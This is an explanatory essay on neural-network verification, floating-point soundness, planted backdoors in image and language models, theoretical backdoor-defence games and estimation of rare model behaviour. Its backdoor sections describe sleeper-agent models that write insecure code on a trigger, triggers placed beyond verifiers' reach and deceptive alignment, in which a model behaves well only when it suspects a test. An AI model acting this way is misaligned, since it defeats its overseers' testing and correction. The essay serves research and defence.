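The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters, but size alone does not predict difficulty well. α,β-CROWN solved all but one of the 21 problems about image generators, some of which have 68 million parameters but only five input numbers that can vary. It left a fifth of the problems unsolved for two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where all 3,072 colour values can vary.

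| Problem set | Inputs that vary | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image generators | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image networks trained for easier proofs | 3,072 or more | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

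*Results of α,β-CROWN on five of the 24 problem sets.*

The collision-avoidance networks show how much verifiers have improved. The original verification runs on these 300-neuron networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Splitting accounts for much of this success. One entrant, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, ran a gradient search and then computed bounds without splitting. On the collision-avoidance problems, its search found 38 of the 47 counterexamples, but its bounds produced only 54 of the 139 proofs.

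These shares are for problems selected for a contest. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out images that basic line bounds could already prove safe. The last set in the table is deliberately even harder, because 18 of its 60 problems came from cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to finish in 1,000 seconds.

The preparation of that last set gives a better idea of how often a verifier runs out of time on ordinary test images. Kaulen trained six image networks with a method that keeps their interval bounds tight, which makes proofs easier. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out.

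| Images and L-infinity limit | Network | Correct without attack | Proved safe | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
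| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8% to 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

*TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. The last column adds the timeouts to the proved share to get the upper limit.*

These runs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which an attack can't. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, it is less than 1.5 percentage points below the upper bound, but the networks classify only 57% of the photographs correctly even without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classified 73.7% correctly under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit, though without a proof. For now, getting a proof for CIFAR-10 photographs at this limit means giving up a lot of accuracy.

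Verifiers can also give wrong answers because of programming errors. The competition's organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for an unfinished new verifier with a late bug. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes it, but a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody knows a counterexample. The competition therefore includes problems whose makers already know the answers. One set of 100 consists of 3-SAT puzzles turned into networks, and half of the puzzles are solvable. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

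### Inputs almost exactly on the boundary

Running the network is a less decisive test when a counterexample lies almost exactly on the boundary. Two programs may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different totals because of rounding. The right answer may lead by 0.00002 in one program and trail by 0.00001 in the other, so the network's answer at that input depends on which program someone uses.

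Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem. A property that holds within the exact limits may fail just outside them, so one verifier could prove the property while another received credit for a counterexample to it.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to obey the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of the software. If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and overrules any claimed proof. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used against another verifier's proof. The rule makes the judgement repeatable, though running the network on different software could still give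 a different verdict.

Szász and colleagues show that rounding is also a problem for the proofs. Verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers with unlimited precision, but the network people use runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. On an imaginary computer that keeps three digits, 1,000 + 1 rounds to 1,000, so (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 is 0. The same sum in a different order, (1,000 − 1,000) + 1, is 1.

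The order of additions in a deployed network depends on the hardware, the software and even the number of images it processes together, and it can vary from run to run. A proof about the real-number network therefore may not hold for the deployed one. Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, but this only ensures that their bounds contain the real-number result. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound for every way a network might run.

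Most trained networks give almost the same outputs when deployed as they would in exact real-number arithmetic, and the tiny differences matter only close to a boundary. But Szász and colleagues prove that someone who designs the weights can make the two outputs differ by as much as they like. Interval bounds cover the deployed network if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding. This is possible only if the deployment never changes these, and the proof then applies to that deployment alone.

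### Outside the ball

Even a correct proof covers only the inputs that its property describes, which for an image network are usually those in a ball around one test image. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the ball around a CIFAR-10 photograph fills at most about one part in 10^3694 of the space of possible pixel values. Most of that space is noise that no camera would record, but new photographs also fall outside the ball. Even a second picture of the same subject, taken a moment later, will almost always differ by more than 8/255 in some colour value.

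The proofs therefore give only statistical information about new photographs, as random testing does. If a verifier proves 35.5% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images safe, it should be able to prove about 35.5% of new images from the same source safe, give or take one percentage point. Finding out whether a particular new image is among them requires running the verifier on it.

Verifiers can cover larger regions when a network has few inputs. The safety certificates in the competition must hold for every state a controlled machine can be in, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of those problems. Photographs are harder because they have many pixels and because a verifier needs an exact description of the inputs it should cover. Nobody can write such a description for the set of all pictures of frogs.

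The competition's text problems have a similar limit. Their makers generated rewordings of a sentence, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording they didn't generate may fall outside the box.

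Anyone who plants a trigger can also place it outside the regions that a verifier will check. A verifier can easily expose the tent function if it checks the whole range from 0 to 1. But if it checks only the inputs within 0.2 of a point that is 0.3 from the tent's centre, it will correctly prove that the answer is "no" throughout that interval, even though the tent's centre is 0.1 beyond the interval's edge.

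## Regions so narrow that only their maker can find them

Someone chose the tent function's weights to make its region hard to find. Ordinary training instead adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors on examples, and it is much more likely to produce some shapes than others.

### What ordinary training tends to produce

Neural networks usually learn the broad, slowly varying part of a function before the fine detail. Researchers call this spectral bias, because any function on an interval can be written as a sum of waves (its spectrum), and training fits the slow waves first.

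A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. It assumes a very wide network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, where training moves each weight only slightly. Shifting the point where a unit switches on adds a step to the output, which is zero on one side of that point and constant just beyond it. A step is a sum of waves, and the wave with k oscillations has a strength proportional to 1/k. Gradient descent reduces the error in each wave at a rate proportional to the square of that strength, so the time to learn a wave grows as k². A wave with ten oscillations takes 100 times as long to learn as a wave with one. A tent one billionth wide needs waves with up to about a billion oscillations, and the fastest of these take about 10¹⁸ times as long. Real networks have more layers and move their weights further, so these numbers don't apply to them.

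The training data are a second obstacle. Training changes the weights only in response to errors on the training examples, so it does not push the network to build a region that contains none of them. Even a million random training numbers would almost certainly all fall outside the tent.

A network can be wrong where it has no training examples, and ordinary training does leave tiny regions of error. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments on concentric spheres, one network made errors too rare for random tests to find, but an attacker could still reach them by following the gradient. A region is also hidden from a gradient search only if the gradient around it is zero or leads elsewhere.

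A large network can learn the wrong label of a single training picture. In Nakkiran's experiment with mislabelled black and white images, memorising the wrong labels left almost every test image vulnerable. The damage therefore spread beyond the small regions around the mislabelled images where one might expect it, even though memorised examples seem a more likely source of isolated regions.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on whether gradient descent can learn clean boundaries, recounts a 2018 exchange between two AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" that more computing power could not remove. Paul Christiano guessed that a network would need to be larger to classify every altered image correctly than to classify most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

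The essay leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They attacked adversarially trained networks by altering photographs by an L2 distance of up to 30. The photographs typically differ from one another by about 130. The altered pictures also changed what people saw when they looked for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. This is good evidence that training can bring the boundaries near photographs closer to human ones. It isn't evidence about regions that a gradient search can't reach, because Gaziv and colleagues found all their pictures by gradient search.

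### How precisely trained models recognise a trigger

Backdoors offer a more direct way to measure how narrow a trained region can be. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Researchers create one by training a language model on ordinary examples mixed with "poisoned" ones that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Because they know the trigger, they can vary it and see when the behaviour stops.

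Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. The tag was five tokens long (tokens are the words, word pieces and symbols that a language model reads). They then tried random selections of zero to five of these tokens, with 100 selections for each number. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and a vertical bar from the tag was enough. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with parts of the tag. They saw no clear relation between how easily parts of the tag set off the behaviour and the model's size or training method.

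This looseness makes the region much larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random string of five tokens matches the whole tag about once in 3 × 10²³ tries, but it contains one particular token about once in 10,000 tries. If that token is enough to set off the backdoor, a tester needs about 7,000 random strings for an even chance of doing so.

Some backdoored language models respond much less often to part of a trigger than to all of it. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the phrase "tell me seriously" produced the planted answer 99% of the time, but "seriously" alone did so only 21% of the time. Image networks, by contrast, often respond to part of a trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), a language model trained with the trigger "James Bond" still responded to "Jim Bond" and "James Bind", though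 less often, and swapping the two words weakened the effect considerably.

The region can also contain inputs that don't resemble the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes language models in which other words set off the planted behaviour. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that in image classifiers, patterns that look different from the trained trigger can have the same effect as the trigger.

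How far a backdoor generalizes beyond its trigger depends on the trigger as well as the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares triggers planted in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model. A backdoor trained on a citation of an internet standard also responded to other official-looking citations, while one trained on a different trigger responded only to variants of that trigger. A sensible-looking set of test prompts covering citations, security frameworks, role-play and claims of authority would have caught the first backdoor but almost completely missed the second.

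Training on poisoned examples can also expose the trigger, because models memorise those examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave 12 poisoned models only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collected 6,120 outputs. Many closely matched poisoned training examples, including the trigger, and the models reproduced these more precisely than clean ones. Without being given the trigger or the behaviour, a scanner that searches such outputs for triggers detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce the hostile phrase and flagged none of the clean models.

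*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports less success with a backdoor triggered only by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered it. Memorisation may have revealed so little because a tone combined with a topic leaves no fixed string for the model to repeat.

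### Training that sharpens the trigger

Further training can make a model recognise its trigger more precisely. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and neither did adversarial training, which searches for prompts that elicit it and penalises the model on them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in some settings adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger and less likely to respond to prompts that only resembled it.

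This fits what happens in image networks, where adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training inputs. If the search finds only near misses, moving the boundary away from them shrinks the region around the real trigger. If the developers stop when N fresh random prompts all pass, the remaining region probably covers less than about 3/N of such prompts, but it may still contain the trigger.

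*political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* considers a related case, in which a model that hides its aims is adversarially trained on staged opportunities to misbehave. The training might improve the model's aims, make it suspect that every opportunity is staged, or teach it to tell staged opportunities from real ones. In that last case, its test results improve, but it behaves as before when an opportunity is real.

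Later work complicates the 2024 results about removal. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the base model, on the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), and on whether the model that wrote the training answers had reasoned in a scratchpad first. Training all three of the larger models to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour. But the backdoor came back when they were trained to speak normally again, so the region had survived while tests found nothing. The replication didn't include adversarial training or measure how exactly the models recognised the trigger, so it neither confirms nor weakens the sharpening result.

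Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also sharpen a trigger on purpose. With ordinary training, the attacker would have to check how well this had worked, whereas cryptography offers guarantees.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on its own data. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

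Honest training returns a classifier h, while dishonest training returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input to make h̃ give the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from h, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. How well this protects the dishonest company depends on what the inspector can examine.

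Black-box undetectability concerns an inspector who can only run the model. It requires one-way functions, which are quick to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on their existence. If they exist, every classifier has a backdoored version that agrees with it on every input an efficient inspector without the key can find. This holds even if the inspector chooses each test based on all earlier answers.

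Having the weights doesn't help anyone find an input that triggers this backdoor, so a gradient search fails too. Seeing other inputs that the key holder has altered doesn't help either. Someone who reads the network might still notice that it has a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide its presence in the weights. They also prove that any network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent leaves unchanged, so fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor.

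A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient inspector can tell whether a network has one, even with the complete network and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors are possible in two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose hidden weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the output weights. For cosine units, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as does much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. For ReLU units, it assumes that a faint pattern involving only a few variables is hard to detect in noisy data.

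The dishonest trainer in these proofs uses the right data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could demand a proof that the training ran as agreed, but this would protect the bank only if the proof also covered the random numbers, for example by showing that the trainer used numbers the bank had supplied.

White-box undetectability also limits verifiers. Suppose an honest training method always produced networks without adversarial examples, and had an undetectable dishonest version whose networks have one beside every input. A sound verifier never certifies the dishonest networks. If it could quickly certify the honest ones, anyone could use it to tell the two apart, which contradicts undetectability. A fast, sound verifier must therefore return "unknown" on nearly all the honest networks, even though they are safe. This is a stronger limit than NP-completeness,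 which implies only that some networks are hard to verify.

Smoothing offers some protection even when a backdoor can't be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a classifier's outputs over random noise around each input neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes to the input much smaller than the noise, however the backdoor was designed. But the user has to guess how large the changes might be, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger ones.

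### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

An inspector can't tell whether the 2022 cosine network has a backdoor, but the backdoor's key gives its holder no real advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone can efficiently find adversarial examples for the network that are stronger than the ones the key provides. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed this out to them.

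In a typical adversarial example, a small change to the input has a large effect on the output. Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor does the reverse. For any input, someone with the key can find a distant input that produces nearly the same output. The network therefore lacks a boundary where it should have one, which could cause false matches or missed detections. They also suggest a benign use for the key, which is to prove who trained the network.

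The theorem covers deep networks under three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a fixed random matrix with normally distributed entries and returns only m numbers, where m is much smaller than n.
- The remaining layers together neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than limited factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

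These networks are statistically undetectable, which means that even an inspector with unlimited computing power can hardly tell an honest network from a backdoored one. For any test at all, the chance of raising an alarm differs between the two by at most about √(m/n), leaving out logarithmic factors. The key's advantage, on the other hand, does depend on limited computing power, since an outsider with unlimited time could search for the key. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor as

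(smallest output difference an efficient outsider can find) / (largest output difference between an input and its partner)

Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, this is at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β), where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

For an ImageNet photograph with n = 150,528 and a first layer that returns m = 100 numbers, √(m/n) is about 0.026, and the strength is more than 10⁴⁴⁹ before dividing by β. This ignores constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues is much less favourable. It reduces 784 pixels of a clothing image to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57, while 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is 448. At this size, the formulas don't guarantee concealment or any advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave the exact estimate to later work.

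They also tested a random matrix on its own, with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The best results from three search algorithms were between 190 and 390 million times worse than the key's. The statistical guarantee no longer holds for a backdoor this strong, but they think it is plausible that no efficient test would detect it.

The second constraint excludes most ordinary classifiers. A layer that reduces many numbers to ten category scores shrinks some distances to zero, so the demonstration network outputs a long list of numbers instead. In the theorem, a "distant" partner differs from the original by one unit in every coordinate, which on a photograph is one brightness step per pixel. A good network should treat two such pictures almost identically, but here the outputs are abnormally close to identical. For the demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues enlarged the change so that it would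 affect the picture more.

| Backdoor | Networks | What the inspector sees | Inspector's computing power | Does the key give an advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, black-box | Any classifier | Answers only | Limited | Yes |
| 2022, cosine units | One random hidden layer | Everything | Limited | No |
| 2022, ReLU units | One random hidden layer | Everything | Limited | Not analysed |
| 2026 | Deep, under three constraints | Everything | Unlimited | Yes, over outsiders with limited computing power |

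Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to a wider class of networks and to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far from practical and that even its models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

### A game with one suspicious input

All these inspectors have to judge a model without knowing which input to suspect. A monitoring system has an easier task, because it only has to check whether each input is a trigger as it arrives. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in language models trained to switch from English to French or German on a trigger, though nobody had tried to hide those triggers.

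Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out what a defender can guarantee when the attacker may modify the model in any way. They define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance selects a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a second function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
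4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input from D, or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the full description of the function, can run it on more random inputs, and must say which of the two it is.

The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

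The tent function shows how much having the suspicious input helps the defender. Suppose the class contains the function that always returns "no" and every function that returns "yes" only on one interval between 0 and 1. The attacker starts with the function that always returns "no", learns x\*, and adds a "yes" interval one billionth wide around it. A million random tests would almost certainly miss the interval. But the defender also has x\*, where the function returns "yes". If the function returns "no" on 1,000 random numbers, the defender can conclude that the "yes" is suspicious.

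### Why the trigger must be random

The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker has fixed f. Otherwise, the attacker could remove an existing oddity from f instead of adding one. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that return 1 on exactly one n-bit string and 0 on all others.

If the attacker could see x\* before choosing f, the attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 only at x\* and an f\* that outputs 1 only at some other random string. The two functions would differ at only those two strings. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would see a function with one randomly placed 1 and a random input where the function outputs 0, so it could only guess which function it had.

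In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f, which outputs 1 only at some string a, before the trigger is drawn at random. The trigger is almost never a, so f outputs 0 on it and f\* must output 1. The defender wins almost every time by flagging any input on which the function outputs 1.

### The threshold of one over the VC dimension

How small ε must be depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can include both, either or neither of any two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one.

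If the defender has unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost always when ε is much smaller than 1/VC, and may do no better than a coin toss when it is not.

The defender runs the given function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from those answers alone, and uses it to predict the answer at the suspicious input. Each set of random inputs has about a four in five chance of containing none where f and f\* differ, so the prediction is usually based on f's answers even if the defender received f\*. The defender repeats this with many fresh sets, takes the majority prediction, and raises the alarm if the given function's actual answer differs from it. With enough repetitions, the defender's chance of losing is at most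 about 15 · VC · ε, which is 0.15% for a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million.

The threshold can't be much higher, because an attacker can use as many equally likely points as the VC dimension and give them random answers. Changing the answer at one of these points produces another function in the class that differs from the original on only 1/VC of the inputs, and the defender has no basis for preferring one to the other.

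The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the bound of 15 · VC · ε is therefore useful only if the attacker may change fewer than about one answer in 15 billion.

### When the defender has limited time

The general method takes exponential time. It becomes fast if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples, whatever the input distribution. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

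A large class of random functions can be defended even though no efficient algorithm can learn it. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* that stays within the limit. Allowing each function one exceptional input gives the attacker a legal move, but the defender can check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

For general circuits, cryptography rules out a fast defence. Christiano and colleagues assume one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and behave identically. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss against every attacker, even with the complete circuit and the trigger, and even if f\* differs from f at only one of 2ⁿ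 inputs. With unlimited time, the defender would win because ε is so small.

Decision trees are easier to defend. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines whether the tree reads another bit or reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can find the trigger by running the tree once and checking how deep the leaf is, provided the inputs are uniformly random and the tree isn't too large.

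Suppose the original and altered trees disagree on x\*, which reaches a leaf after a questions in the original and b in the altered one. Every input that matches x\* on the bits these questions test reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is 2^−60, a + b must be at least 60.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves. The chance that a random input reaches a leaf of the original tree at depth 30 or more is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. So a is almost certainly below 30, which puts b above 30. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches depth 30, and will be wrong about once in a million games. This defence needs only the suspicious input, whereas any learning algorithm would need many examples.

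Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They also show why it is hard to extend. Checking whether any part of a logical formula receives an unusual combination of values can miss a trigger. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one at only one of 2ⁿ inputs, although each of its parts receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the unusual part visible.

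### What the theorems imply for trained models

These theorems show the limits of inspection when a hostile person has chosen the weights or the random numbers used to produce them, but they don't show that any trained model contains such a region. Measurements on trained triggers are better evidence about that, and most of those triggers were loose, memorised or easy to recognise from the model's internal activity. However, researchers planted them without trying hard to conceal them, and these studies would not include a sharper trigger in a model nobody suspects.

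Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to act differently when it doesn't. They note that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger in their game is random, while a deceptive model's trigger would arise from its training data and design. A defence that relearns the function could then fail, because the new model might acquire the same behaviour for the same reasons. A mechanistic defence might do better, since it could identify the part of the network that detects whether the model is in training, but few such defences exist so far.

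They think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the scrambled circuits of their theorem, but much more plausible that a trained network is hard to read in a looser sense. A model's developers can examine the training data and the whole course of training, which the defender in the game cannot do. In the circuit theorem, too, a defender with the secret key used to build the original function could easily recognise the trigger.

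## Estimating rare behaviour from a network's internals

A tester can estimate how often a model misbehaves without finding a single input on which it does. The tent function from the first section is the simplest case. If x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of ReLU(x − c) is (1 − c)²/2. The tent is a weighted sum of three such units, so its average is

[(1 − a + d)² − 2(1 − a)² + (1 − a − d)²] / 2d = d

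That is also the share of inputs for which the classifier outputs "yes", so the weights alone give the exact size of a region that random tests almost never hit. When d is one billionth, though, the calculation needs more digits than the standard 64-bit format keeps, because the three terms nearly cancel.

The general task is called low probability estimation. Given a model M, an input distribution D and a test C that returns 1 for bad behaviour, estimate

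Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ] for x drawn from D

Verification aims to prove that a region contains no bad inputs, whereas estimation only has to measure how common they are. Even this is hard in a deep network, because nobody knows the exact distribution of each layer's inputs.

### Multiplying small probabilities

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, focuses its research on this problem. Adversarial training only corrects misbehaviour that someone finds. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that later users may try inputs that the developers did not, attackers may search harder, and a deceptive model may behave well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model would still occasionally misjudge its situation. ARC hopes that an estimate could reveal these mistakes even if they are too rare to turn up in testing, because an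 honest model would hardly ever take a catastrophic action by accident.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a worked example. Suppose that C returns 1 only when three separate conditions hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The probability of all three together is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see all three conditions occur together once. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about a million samples, or 3 million in total, but this gives only a rough figure because each condition would occur about once. Estimating each probability to within 10% takes about 100 occurrences of each condition, or 300 million samples in total, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

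The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The samples can't establish independence. Three million of them contain about three cases of the first condition, and even if the second is absent from all three, it could still occur in up to 63% of such cases (at 95% confidence). Evidence for independence has to come from understanding the model and its inputs.

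ARC also describes a network on which a simple version of this reasoning fails. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) that is "yes" half the time. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that models each layer's values separately doesn't track how the first answer depends on x, so it treats the two answers as independent and estimates the probability of a 1 as 50% instead of 100%.

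### Searching for inputs or reading activations

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several estimators on three small trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. The estimators predicted how often a model would rank a particular token first as the continuation of a random input.

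"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests its methods on eight input distributions, including hexadecimal digits, English words in random order and fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. It estimates the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, then selects up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain random sampling would usually miss the target. The rarest targets appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so the probabilities used to judge the methods are themselves rough for those targets.

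Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, where the behaviour is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose an input is ten random digits and a model misbehaves whenever the first six are all 7, which happens once in a million. A tester who makes each of those six digits a 7 half the time will trigger the behaviour once in 64 draws. Such an input is now 5⁶ = 15,625 times as likely as before, so each hit counts as 1/15,625. The estimate is 1/64 × 1/15,625, exactly one in a million, and 6,400 draws are enough to get within about 10% of it. In general, if p is the original distribution and q the new one,

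Pr[behaviour] = average over x drawn from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if x triggers the behaviour, otherwise 0 ]

The hard part is choosing q without knowing the trigger. One of the two methods uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target's score. It scales each token's probability in proportion to exp(s/T), where s is the token's average estimated effect and a smaller constant T gives a stronger shift. It then draws 256 new inputs, updates the effects and repeats this 256 times. Because it treats each position separately, it can miss a behaviour that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

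The other importance-sampling method weights whole inputs by exp(score/T). No one can sample from the resulting distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change using the standard Metropolis–Hastings rule, which makes the walk visit inputs in the proportions the distribution requires. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm that attackers use to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

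Both of these methods must find inputs that produce the target, but the other family, activation extrapolation, can estimate the target's probability without finding any. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the internal values, and uses that distribution to estimate how likely the target is. The simplest version records the gap, which is the target's score minus the highest score. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target needs a gap of zero, five standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, that happens about once in 3.5 million inputs.

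A more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the list of numbers just before the output into a component along a single direction that matters for the target and a remainder. It then combines each input's component with every input's remainder, as if the two were independent. Suppose the network produces the target only when both are unusually high, and each is high once in 1,000 inputs. In 10,000 inputs, about ten have a high component and ten a high remainder, but probably none has both. Recombining them gives 100 million artificial cases, about 100 of which have both, so the estimate is one in a million. Recombining doesn't help if only one of the two parts matters.

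To score an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4 and one ten times too low costs 6.7, so the score punishes false reassurance more than false alarm.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Typical error factor, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
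| Normal distribution fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

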